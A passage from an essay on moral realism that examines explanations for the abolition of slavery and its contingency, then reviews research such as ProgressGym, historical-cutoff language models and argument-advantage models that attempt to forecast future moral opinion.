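Societies have converged mainly on certain laws, such as those on slavery and women's right to vote, and not on the values that surveys have measured since 1981. We don't know whether they have converged over longer periods. Hanson says on Overcoming Bias that it is not obvious that opinions vary less now than thousands of years ago, and no data could settle the question.

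This weakens Huemer's argument, because he said realism should lead us to expect convergence. He can still say that societies are learning the same truths at different speeds, but then he has to explain why some societies' views have hardly changed in 40 years, although their citizens can easily find out what people elsewhere believe and why.

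## Why slavery was abolished

Slavery existed for thousands of years before anyone organised a movement to end it. In 1688 four Quaker settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against it, but many other Quakers went on owning and trading slaves. The Quakers resolved to rid themselves of slaveholding only between 1758 and 1761, as the historian David Brion Davis notes in The New York Review of Books. In 1787 a small group in London, most of them Quakers, formed a society to end the British slave trade.

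Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791. Within two years they had forced French officials there to declare them free, and in 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies. Napoleon set out to restore it in 1802, but his army lost in Saint-Domingue, and the former slaves founded Haiti in 1804.

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807. Its Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 freed about 800,000 people in the colonies, though most first had to work four more years as unpaid "apprentices". The United States banned slave imports from 1808 but did not free its nearly four million slaves until 1865, after the Civil War. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850, when British warships were seizing slave ships in its waters, and abolished slavery in 1888.

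Many later abolitions also followed foreign pressure. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how treaties against the slave trade, backed by military force, came to cover much of the world. Ethiopia abolished slavery in 1942, a year after British-led forces drove out its Italian occupiers. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962, after pressure from the United States.

### Economic decline

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to Davis's summary in a 1988 review for The New York Review of Books, Williams argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies declined permanently after American independence. They had poor soil and heavy debts, and depended on duties that protected their sugar from foreign competition. British manufacturers increasingly wanted free trade and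 had less use for such colonies. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda, but he thought that "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation".

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave system was still growing when Parliament ended the slave trade. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape report in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising.

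The decline came after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Over the next 35 years, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. British planters could no longer import enslaved workers, as their competitors still did. So ending the trade seems to have caused much of the decline that Williams used to explain abolition.

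Slave prices provide another test. A buyer was paying for work that he expected to extract in the future, so if the work brings in the same profit every year for T years and the interest rate is r, then roughly:

price = yearly profit × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) ÷ r

The historian David Eltis found that slave prices in the Americas kept rising in the first six decades of the nineteenth century. Restrictions on the trade explain part of the rise, because they made slaves scarcer, but buyers would hardly have paid such prices if they had thought slavery was dying out by itself. At 8% interest, for example, a buyer who expected 30 years of work from a slave would pay about 11.3 times the yearly profit. If he expected slavery to end in ten years without compensation, he would pay only about 6.7 times, or 40% less.

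Some historians still defend part of Williams's explanation. David Beck Ryden argues that a glut of sugar shortly before 1807 hurt the planters and weakened their position in Parliament. The glut could help explain why Parliament acted in 1807 and not in 1792, when the Commons voted for gradual abolition and the Lords blocked it. It does not explain why Britain then spent 60 years trying to stop other countries' slave trade.

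### What abolition cost Britain

Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation under the 1833 act, and paid the slaves nothing. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) writes that this was 40% of the government's annual spending, and that the government finished repaying the loan only in 2015. He adds that sugar prices rose by about half, which cost the British public another £21 million over seven years.

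Kaufmann and Pape estimated the total cost to Britain of acting against the slave trade between 1808 and 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
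| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

The items add up to 1.95%, but the published total leaves out the exports to West Africa, perhaps because the slave-trade figure already includes some of them.

MacAskill describes this as the cost of enforcing abolition and says it was several times what Britain now spends on foreign aid. But naval, diplomatic and legal costs, plus compensation, came to only 0.14% of national income. Most of the rest is an estimate of the business Britain gave up, which depends on how much it would otherwise have kept. Rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national income in untied aid between 1975 and 1996, so Britain's direct spending on the campaign was not unusually generous.

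The larger figure is still good evidence against Williams, because leaving a dying industry would not have cost so much. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and it led to war scares with the United States and Spain. The Protestant Dissenters who formed the core of the movement paid higher prices and taxes, like everyone else.

Politicians who wanted to stop paying for Britain's naval patrols forced several votes on the issue. The economists Gwee and Tan studied these votes and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Material interest therefore seems a poor explanation of why Britain continued them.

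Sympathy for slaves was not necessarily the main motive. Kaufmann and Pape think many abolitionists were chiefly concerned with the sins of their own country, and saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English society. They doubt that any country would make such sacrifices purely for the good of foreigners. The abolitionists also needed political luck. At several points, a party leader needed their votes and gave them what they wanted in return.

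### Wage labour as an alternative

Williams also thought that free-market ideas turned Britain against slavery. The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that this part of the explanation has lasted better than the claim about decline. Eltis points out that earlier British writers had seen low wages and harsh vagrancy laws as the way to make people work. Some, including the philosopher George Berkeley, recommended enslaving beggars. By the late eighteenth century, employers had found that people would work harder for wages if there were things they wanted to buy. Enslaved people produced many of those things, such as sugar, coffee and tobacco, so slavery helped to create an economy in which forced labour seemed unnecessary.

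Many leading British abolitionists were Quaker merchants, bankers and manufacturers. Davis suggested in 1975 that by treating slavery as a uniquely terrible evil, they made wage labour look like freedom, however long the hours. He thought this was unplanned, and that their social position influenced which kinds of suffering they noticed. William Wilberforce, for example, led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade and also supported a ban on trade unions in 1799.

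Thomas Haskell objected in 1985 that if the abolitionists did not intend this benefit to employers, it does not explain why they acted. He thought that markets had changed what people felt responsible for. Most of us know that strangers are starving in other countries, and we could sell our possessions and fly out to help one of them, but we don't usually feel guilty for staying at home. Haskell argued that people feel obliged to stop a harm only under certain conditions:

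1. They believe that they ought to help strangers.
2. They see themselves as causally involved in the harm.
3. They know a way to stop it.
4. That way is so ordinary that failing to use it would seem like a choice.

Through trade, people learned to keep long-term promises and to think about the distant effects of their actions. A Londoner used to credit and contracts could more easily see that buying sugar supported slavery in Jamaica, and that a boycott or petition might help end it.

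If Haskell is right, people became abolitionists partly by learning something true about the effects of their own behaviour. On Davis's account, their interests directed their attention to slavery, and might have done so even if slavery had been no worse than factory work. Both explanations could be partly true, but neither fits the Netherlands. It had one of the most commercial economies in Europe but hardly any popular movement against slavery, and it abolished slavery in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863.

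The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that to turn against slavery, most people needed to be able to imagine doing without it, not to discover that it was wrong. As long as slavery seemed a necessary part of the world, condemning it was like condemning disease. Where wage labour had become normal, people could see slavery as a society's choice. This would explain why the abolition movement began in the northern American colonies and Britain and not in Barbados, where slavery supported the whole economy. Barbados had Quakers too, but the historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that they never became significant abolitionists.

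However, wage labour was a poor substitute for slavery on sugar plantations. When apprenticeship ended in 1838, many freed people left the plantations or refused to work under the old conditions. Planters in Trinidad and Guiana brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured workers from India. So if Pleasants is right, what mattered in Britain was the *belief* that free labour would work as well. Adam Smith had encouraged this belief by arguing that slave labour was the most expensive kind. *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett 2025) presents Smith's explanation for the persistence of slavery as both psychological and economic. Smith thought that people like to dominate others, even to their own disadvantage.

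Some abolitionists may have reached a true moral conclusion partly because of a mistaken economic forecast, which complicates the comparison between abolition and discovery. Wage labour had also been common in western Europe for centuries, so it could have made abolition possible without determining when people would attempt it.

### Why the movement began in Britain

Brown attributes the timing to the American Revolution. The idea of natural rights was centuries old, but few people had applied it to enslaved Africans. When American colonists used it against Parliament in the 1760s and 1770s, the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet and others asked whether slaves had natural rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves.

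By blaming each other for slavery, Britons and American colonists treated it as something for which particular people were responsible, though neither side planned to free anyone. Opposing slavery could therefore show that a person or a country was virtuous. This became more attractive in Britain after it lost the war, when many people were asking what had gone wrong with the empire. Independence had also removed American slaveholders from the empire, so Caribbean planters had fewer allies.

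In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview, Brown says that almost all the abolitionists had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition, though he does not think they were insincere. Evangelicals wanted to make religion more respected. Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a group. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important campaigner in Britain, was in his twenties and wanted to make a name for himself. Brown also says that few if any of these people asked slaves what they wanted.

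In 1833 about 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and one petition, nearly half a mile long, carried the names of 187,000 women. Signatures in favour outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. Brown points out that most signers had little to lose, since few of them owned slaves or knew anyone who did. This weakens the number of signatures as evidence of moral commitment. But British people seldom signed petitions in such numbers for other causes in which they also had little to lose.

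Public support was not enough to change the law without political changes that had little to do with slavery. Parliament abolished the slave trade after William Pitt's death in 1806 brought in a government with several long-standing abolitionists. It abolished slavery a year after the Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote and removed many of the planters' allies from the Commons.

The campaigners also learned to argue from national interest. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped design a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to enemy and foreign colonies. Its supporters presented it as a war measure, and it passed with little resistance. *From Moral Condemnation to Economic Strategies* (Santin, 2014) examines this change in how the campaigners presented abolition. Moral conviction seems to have kept the campaign going for 20 years, but some of the decisive votes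 appear to have depended on other reasons.

### National honour

Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Honor Code* (2010) also gives pride an important role. Appiah compares British abolition with the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China. In each case, he says, people had long known the moral arguments but changed their behaviour only when the practice began to seem dishonourable. In one rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 99% to zero between 1889 and 1919, after reformers argued that the custom made China look ridiculous to foreigners.

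According to Davis's review, Appiah argues that honour played a part in British abolition in three ways. Britain wanted to look better than its American and French rivals. Industrial towns competed to send the largest petitions. Workers, who lived by manual labour, resented an institution that treated it as degrading.

The last of these is the most useful for explaining why so many workers signed petitions. It is close to self-interest, but the workers' interest was in respect, which they could gain for their own labour only by denying that labour made anyone inferior. Davis praises this part of the book but thinks that Appiah relies too much on a single cause. He also denies that the moral arguments had stayed the same. Benezet and the Methodists were saying new things about cruelty and sin, and many people read them for the first time in the late eighteenth century.

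Even if honour led to abolition, it could have led to something else, just as it led gentlemen to fight duels. Honour improves people's behaviour only when those whose respect they want already disapprove of something bad, so Appiah still needs to explain where that disapproval came from.

### Resistance by slaves

Slaves resisted long before abolitionism began. They ran away, attacked their owners and founded independent settlements, but mostly they were trying to free themselves and people close to them. Slave owners used extreme violence to prevent revolts. Haiti was the only place where slaves overthrew the whole system, and they were helped by the French Revolution, which divided their rulers, and by a yellow fever epidemic that killed much of Napoleon's army.

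The effect of revolts elsewhere depended on the political situation. In the 1790s, the violence in France and Saint-Domingue gave British opponents of abolition a strong argument, and the campaign stalled. But the rebellion of tens of thousands of slaves in Jamaica at the end of 1831 probably hastened emancipation. The authorities executed more than 300 of the slaves, and white colonists burned down missionaries' chapels, which angered religious voters in Britain. The rebellion also helped convince members of Parliament that keeping slavery was dangerous.

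In the United States, about half a million slaves escaped to Union lines during the Civil War, and nearly 180,000 black soldiers fought in the Union army. In Brazil, so many slaves were walking off the coffee plantations by 1887 that the army asked to be excused from chasing them. The law that abolished slavery there in 1888 was partly a legal recognition of these escapes.

In her study of British abolition, Anderson treats slave revolts and mass petitions as examples of contention, which she thinks can correct powerful people's biases. Her account fits the abolition of slavery in 1833 better than the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. Slaves' resistance also supports Joshua Cohen's view that slavery's injustice made it hard to maintain. But resistance seems to have been most effective when the slaves' rulers were divided or free people were already campaigning on the slaves' side.

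### Could abolition have failed to happen?

MacAskill argues that the modern world could easily have had widespread legal slavery. Abolition spread around the globe in a single wave, so we cannot check how often it would happen if history ran again. MacAskill asks whether abolition is more like the use of electricity, which was almost inevitable, or more like the wearing of neckties, which became nearly universal but could easily not have.

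He gives several reasons for doubting that abolition was inevitable. Machines did not replace most slave labour, since workers in the American South still picked cotton mainly by hand until after the Second World War. Chinese rulers restricted slavery several times, but it returned under new dynasties. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers, and Soviet camps held about six million people in 1946. The French abolition campaign was partly an offshoot of the British one. People can also live with inconsistent values for a very long time. The United States banned slavery in 1865 except as a punishment for crime, and in the early twentieth century Mississippi ran a profitable prison farm where guards whipped convicts as they picked cotton.

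These examples show that forced labour can return, but some of them also count slightly against MacAskill. The Soviet government released most of its camp prisoners within a few years of Stalin's death, though no foreign army forced it to. MacAskill himself claims only that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent, in a passage quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*.

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome could easily have been different had particular events gone otherwise, and several outcomes are at stake here. The *date* of abolition could have been highly contingent even if abolition itself was almost certain to come. Suppose that in each decade after 1780 there was a fixed chance that a successful movement would begin somewhere. The probability that none has begun after n decades is

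(1 − chance per decade)^n

| Chance per decade | No movement after 100 years | After 240 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 79% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 29% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.5% | almost 0% |

The percentages in the first column are invented. In the middle row, a movement is unlikely to begin in any particular decade, and there is a fair chance that none would have begun by now. But one is almost certain to begin within a thousand years. Someone could therefore agree with everything Brown says about the 1780s and still think that slavery was bound to end eventually.

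This assumes that the chance stays the same. Thousands of years passed without such a movement, so the chance must once have been very small. Cheap printing, wage labour and mass petitions may have raised it. It could also have fallen again. Many white Southerners defended slavery more confidently in the 1850s than their grandparents had, and if the Confederacy had won independence, its government could have suppressed opponents of slavery for generations. MacAskill worries most that values can become fixed in this way after a short period in which they are easy to change.

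Historians mostly agree that abolition was not inevitable, but they mean different things by this. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown emphasises an unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasises the choices activists made in it. Michael Taylor makes a claim about the date, arguing that British emancipation could have come decades later than 1833. The campaigner Thomas Fowell Buxton was also talking about the date when he reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within 70 years.

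Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely". He explained that a movement was unlikely to start, but that once one existed, some law against slavery became far more probable. He was more cautious in the other interview. He said he did not claim abolition was unlikely, only that it was not a natural result of modernisation, and that without Britain's power slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

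He also overstates his case when he says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Vermont, then a self-declared republic, banned slavery in 1777, ten years before the London society existed. Haiti's slaves freed themselves while Britain was still the leading slave-trading nation, and they fought off both British and French invasions. Korea's government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801, after decades in which hired labour had become more common and many slaves had fled. It did not free privately owned slaves until 1894.

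MacAskill says that independent antislavery movements would be strong evidence that abolition was likely. These cases are some evidence of this, though they are few and Vermont shared much of its political thought with Britain. They suggest that slavery would probably have ended in some places without the British campaign, but it is much less certain that it would have ended everywhere. Around a fifth of Ethiopia's population was still enslaved in the 1930s, after a century of British pressure on other countries.

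### What abolition is evidence for

The explanations lead to different expectations about when and where slavery should have ended, and who should have led the way:

| Explanation | When | Where first | Who leads | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | When profits fall | The least profitable colonies | Investors and manufacturers | Poor for Britain, which acted near the peak |
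| A workable alternative | Once wage labour is normal | Commercial societies with few slaves | People used to hiring workers | Good for Britain and the northern states, poor for the Netherlands |
| Politics and honour | After a crisis or national defeat | Where opposing slavery wins respect cheaply | Activists with several motives | Good for Britain in the 1780s, poor for Haiti |
| Resistance | When rulers are weak or divided | Where slaves are numerous | Slaves | Good for Haiti, partial for Britain in 1833 and Brazil |
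| Moral insight | After better reflection | Hard to say | The least biased people | Fits Benezet, but does not explain the date |

The explanations are compatible, and explaining British abolition probably requires several of them. Wage labour made it possible to imagine ending slavery, the American war made slavery a political issue, and activists used the opportunity. Rebels and a reformed Parliament then helped to end slavery.

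This history counts against explaining abolition purely by material interests, and Huemer could have used it more boldly than he did. In a passage that Hopster quotes, he lists slavery "becoming economically inefficient" among the trends that his opponents would have to call a coincidence. But if Drescher and Eltis are right, British slavery was not becoming inefficient, and many people opposed it at some cost to their country.

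But a moral belief can change history without being true. The crusaders of 1096 sold or mortgaged their land to pay for the journey to Jerusalem, and many died on the way. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they believed God wanted them to go, but not that the belief was true. The cost of British abolition similarly shows that the abolitionists were sincere. Antirealists expect sincere people to make sacrifices just as much as realists do, so this evidence has a ratio of about 1 in the odds formula.

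The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson used interviews with sailors and ships' records to show that the trade killed large numbers of British seamen as well as slaves. The abolition society published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into it. Supporters of the trade had claimed that slaves travelled in comfort, so people who changed their minds after seeing such evidence had corrected a factual error. A naturalist realist can count this as moral learning. For Huemer it is not enough, because Clarkson's records could not settle whether the harm mattered morally.

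Historians also disagree about whether there was any new moral insight to explain. Brown thinks that anyone who reflected on slavery, in any age, could see that it was wrong, and that the hard part was acting on that belief. Roman lawyers called slavery contrary to nature but still considered it lawful. Davis says that people accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest, and he thinks there was almost a revolution in moral perception in the eighteenth century. If he is right, that change could have been a moral discovery. If Brown and Pleasants are right, abolition mainly shows that people began to act on what they already believed, and it adds little to the evidence that moral beliefs become more accurate over time.

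Contingency also matters to Huemer's argument, because his explanation ends with the claim that people would *probably* abolish slavery eventually. If MacAskill is right that slavery could have lasted indefinitely, this claim is false, or true only if "eventually" can mean thousands of years. A realist can accept that abolition could easily have come a century later, since people can be slow to notice truths. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, for example, and biologists ignored them until 1900.

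## Predicting future moral views and learning moral facts

If abolition depended partly on luck, the next great moral change may be hard to foresee. Some philosophers and computer scientists still hope that a learner could predict which present views later generations will reject, and give them up sooner. A learner here is any person, institution or computer program that draws moral conclusions from history.

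A learner has to decide which part of past moral change to extend. It could extend the *verdicts*. People stopped accepting slavery, then the exclusion of women from politics, so perhaps they will stop accepting factory farming next. It could extend the *reasons* people gave. If cruelty was a good reason for banning the slave trade, it may also be a good reason for banning battery cages. Or it could extend the *process* that changed people's minds. For example, it could find out how hens live and tell people who eat eggs. This leaves the answer open, since those people might decide that cages are acceptable.

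### One history, several rules

Past verdicts fit more than one rule. Abolition, votes for women and the legalisation of homosexuality all gave weight to people whose interests the law had neglected. They also gave people more liberty, and they broke with tradition. So "count more beings", "allow more liberty" and "defer less to tradition" all fit these reforms, but they point in different directions on questions that are still open:

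| Rule | Embryos | Wild animals | Assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count more beings | Protect them | Help them when they suffer | No clear answer |
| Allow more liberty | Let the woman decide | Leave them alone | Allow it |
| Defer less to tradition | Reconsider old bans on abortion | Question the custom of leaving nature alone | Reconsider the old ban |

Opponents of abortion sometimes compare embryos to slaves, arguing that both are human beings whose moral status the law has failed to recognize. People who think wild animals matter morally may want to vaccinate them or even protect them from predators, while those who value liberty may prefer not to interfere. Nearly everyone already agrees that dying patients matter morally, so widening the moral circle does not settle whether doctors may help them die.

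Three open yes-or-no questions have 2³ = 8 possible sets of answers, all consistent with everything that has happened so far. A learner could choose the simplest rule that fits the past, but these three rules are about equally simple.

More detailed evidence helps a little, because none of the rules fits all of it. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies with data from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour, which counts against the rule "allow more liberty". On deference, Strimling and colleagues found in their global data that support for traditional gender roles fell, but the share of people who would follow a superior's instructions at work even when they disagreed did not change.

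A learner could repair a rule such as "allow more liberty" by adding the exception "unless it harms others". But people who accept the repaired rule can still disagree about whether abortion harms someone with moral status. A realist might settle that by moral argument, but then the answer comes from the argument rather than from the historical trend.

### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made the first large attempt to teach computers to extrapolate from the history of moral views. They worried that language models learn present-day moral views and may then help preserve the mistakes in them. They wanted training methods that would let a model anticipate moral progress instead.

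They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two sizes of Llama 3, a language model made by Meta, on that century's text. The 18 models served as stand-ins for people of the past. Each answered a questionnaire of about 5,100 moral questions, which gave it scores on 19 scales, such as how much it favoured honesty over other moral rules. They counted two models' values as similar if their lists of scores pointed in nearly the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions match exactly.

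A separate AI model then moved through history one century at a time, learning from the stand-ins' preferences. There were three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, the AI had to match the values of the current century.
- In PG-Predict, it had to come close to the values of later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, it also influenced the stand-ins, and the test was how close *their* values came to those of later centuries.

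The PG-Predict score gives extra weight to later centuries. For each century, the program takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds these numbers up. If there were only three centuries, an AI with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, from earliest to latest, would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.7. With the same similarities in reverse order, it would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7.

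The simplest method was to follow, by training on the current century's preferences. The alternative was to extrapolate. For each question, the program recorded which of two answers the stand-in preferred as +1 or −1, and continued the series by repeated differences. The formula in the main text would make a first-order forecast a mere copy of the current value. But a theorem in the appendix makes first order a straight line and second order a quadratic curve, which fits the description of following as order zero. On that reading, the two forecasts are:

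straight line, one century ahead = 2 × now − last century

curve, two centuries ahead = 6 × now − 8 × last century + 3 × the century before

If people accepted a practice two centuries ago (−1), rejected it a century ago (+1) and still reject it (+1), the curve gives the strange forecast of a strong return to accepting it (6 − 8 − 3 = −5). The program would then train the AI on five copies of the answer that people had abandoned. The straight line gives 2 − 1 = +1, which is more sensible for a reform that lasts.

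Qiu and colleagues combined each method with two common ways of training a model on preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the AI to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and makes the preferred answers more likely directly. In each century, the AI either built on the previous century's model or started afresh. These are the PG-Predict scores, out of 45:

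| The AI trained on | RLHF, building on the last model | RLHF, starting afresh | DPO, building on the last model | DPO, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current values | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Straight-line forecast | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Curved forecast | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With RLHF, the curved forecast did best, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 for following, but only when the AI started afresh each century. With DPO, following did best, scoring 31.7 against 30.1 for the curved forecast. Every DPO score was higher than every RLHF score, so the training method mattered more than whether the AI looked ahead.

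Some of the low scores probably have little to do with forecasting. Repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer answer questions and scored zero for that round. The curve also extended two centuries ahead and the line only one, so the results do not show which difference mattered. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

The stand-ins are another weakness. Llama 3's training data covered abolition and women's suffrage before the model was trained to represent the thirteenth century, and another modern model had cleaned the old texts and put them into modern English. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century stand-in produced the sentence "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject. Nearly all the documents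 were in English. On some groups of scales, the stand-ins for all nine centuries had similar values, so an AI could come close to future values without predicting much change.

Qiu and colleagues also recognise that extrapolation cannot produce new moral concepts. If Nagel is right that pre-modern people had no idea of government by consent, a learner could not have reached that idea by extrapolating from those people's questionnaire answers, because no question would have mentioned it.

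### Models with historical cutoffs

A fairer test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930 does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

Researchers have recently built several suitable models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, with a cutoff of 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a similar project in Polish and also lists the Ranke-4B family of models, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930.

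None of these projects measures whether a model can predict later moral views. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 historical events to test their model's knowledge and whether it stopped at the cutoff. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people to guess how either Talkie or a modern model would judge moral situations. Those who interacted with Talkie became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral than they are now.

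Even the cutoff can be hard to determine. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. Its makers measured how well the model predicted historical annals for each year. The predictions worsened gradually from an earlier date rather than suddenly at 1840, partly because the court chronicles that dominate the later material stop in 1820.

Researchers could test moral prediction by asking a model from 1913 which practices people would later come to condemn or accept. The questions would have to include views that stayed the same or changed back. Otherwise a model that predicted reform every time would get a perfect score. The researchers would also have to decide how far ahead to look, since a prediction of wide support for compulsory sterilisation would have been right for 1927 but wrong for 1977.

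### Predicting opinion from arguments

Researchers can also forecast moral opinion by studying the reasons people give. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, start from the finding that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while mainly conservatives also respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. The side of an issue that is easier to defend with the widely accepted arguments has an "argument advantage" and should slowly gain support.

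To measure this advantage, they showed people a question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and a list of general arguments. People ticked the arguments that supported their own answer and those that supported the opposite one. Men and women, young and old, and even people on opposite sides of an issue largely agreed about which arguments supported which side.

A simple model shows how the advantage could spread an opinion. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, *m* its share in the whole population, and *a* the size of its advantage, from 0 to 1. People occasionally hear an argument from someone they meet at random. Liberals resist arguments against the favoured opinion, but conservatives find both sides equally persuasive. Then:

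change among liberals ∝ (1 − l)m − (1 − a)l(1 − m)

change among conservatives ∝ m − c

If half of each group holds the opinion at first, the initial change among liberals is proportional to a/4, and there is none among conservatives. But once some liberals have switched, *m* is larger than *c*. Conservatives then hear the favoured opinion more often than its opposite, so they begin to switch too.

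Strimling and colleagues compared this approach with two simpler forecasts of answers to the General Social Survey, a large American survey. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other continued each opinion's past trend. The typical errors, calculated from their published squared errors, were:

| Forecast | 2018 opinions, from 2010 data | 2021 opinions, mostly from 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
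| No change | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Past trend | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Argument advantage | 4.5 points | 5.4 points |

People rated the arguments after most of the change up to 2018 had happened, so the forecast for that year was not a real prediction. Someone who has watched support for gay rights grow may find it easier to think of arguments for gay rights. The test on 2021 is more convincing, because Strimling and colleagues published their predictions before the data came out. The predictions did better than assuming no change, but no better than assuming the past trend would continue. They got the direction of change right for 68% of the 60 opinions, compared with 60% for the past trend.

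That was also an unusually difficult period to forecast. The survey had moved from interviews at home to an online form, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had affected opinion. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 questions connected with these events, the share of changes whose direction they had predicted correctly rose to 76%. But they chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence. Their forecasts run to 2030, which will allow a longer test.

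Other tests suggest that the theory captures a real pattern. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and the trend in support for 35 policies. In the study of 94 societies, the correlation was 0.63 across 33 issues, so argument advantage accounted for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed. The theory failed most clearly on equal rights for immigrants, which had one of the largest argument advantages but lost support.

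The theory also applies to two of the open questions, abortion and euthanasia. Their advantages were only about 0.2, compared with 0.57 for the acceptance of homosexuality, and support for them has grown much more slowly. Nautilus reports that the researchers attribute this to harm and fairness favoring one side less clearly on such issues. If nothing else changes, acceptance of assisted dying should continue to grow slowly.

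A realist may find the theory encouraging, since people learning moral truths might well respond to arguments about harm and fairness. But the model requires only that these arguments persuade more kinds of people, whether or not they are good arguments. If everyone responded to appeals to purity but only some people responded to appeals to harm, the same equations would predict that purity rules would spread.

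It is also uncertain how much such arguments change minds. Strimling and colleagues say that experiments have had mixed results, though Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, report some support from an experiment with 375 people and nine issues. The reasons people state may also not be the ones that move them, so a learner that took stated reasons at face value would learn which reasons sound respectable. According to PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance*, the psychologist Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use arguments about harm strategically in debates about women's control of their bodies.

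### From later opinion to truth

ProgressGym and the opinion forecasts both measure success by closeness to later opinion. To get from there to moral truth, one also needs to know how often opinion moves towards the truth. Suppose a forecaster predicts the direction of opinion correctly with probability *p*, and opinion moves towards the truth with probability *r*. If these are independent, the predicted direction is the true one with probability:

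pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

If *p* is 0.68 and *r* is 0.8, this is about 61%. If *r* is 0.5, the figure is 50%, even for a forecaster who is never wrong about opinion. Larger models and better surveys can raise *p*, but they do not affect *r*, which Huemer and his critics disagree about. Measuring *r* by counting how often past changes led towards present views would be circular.

On Railton's account, a learner would measure signs of discontent, which do not depend on what later generations think. But these signs bear on moral truth only if his definition of rightness is correct, and measuring them leaves out embryos, which show no discontent.

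### Reflection instead of prediction

Several writers would rather have a learner aim at what people would think after reflecting well, whether or not they ever do so. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so a helpful AI should give him box B. Yudkowsky extended the idea to moral values, with the AI working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes largely agreed.

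This resembles Railton's use of Lonnie-Plus, but it applies to everyone at once and does not assume Railton's definition of rightness is correct. It also does not treat every future change in moral views as an improvement, since better-informed people might reject a change that an accurate forecast would predict.

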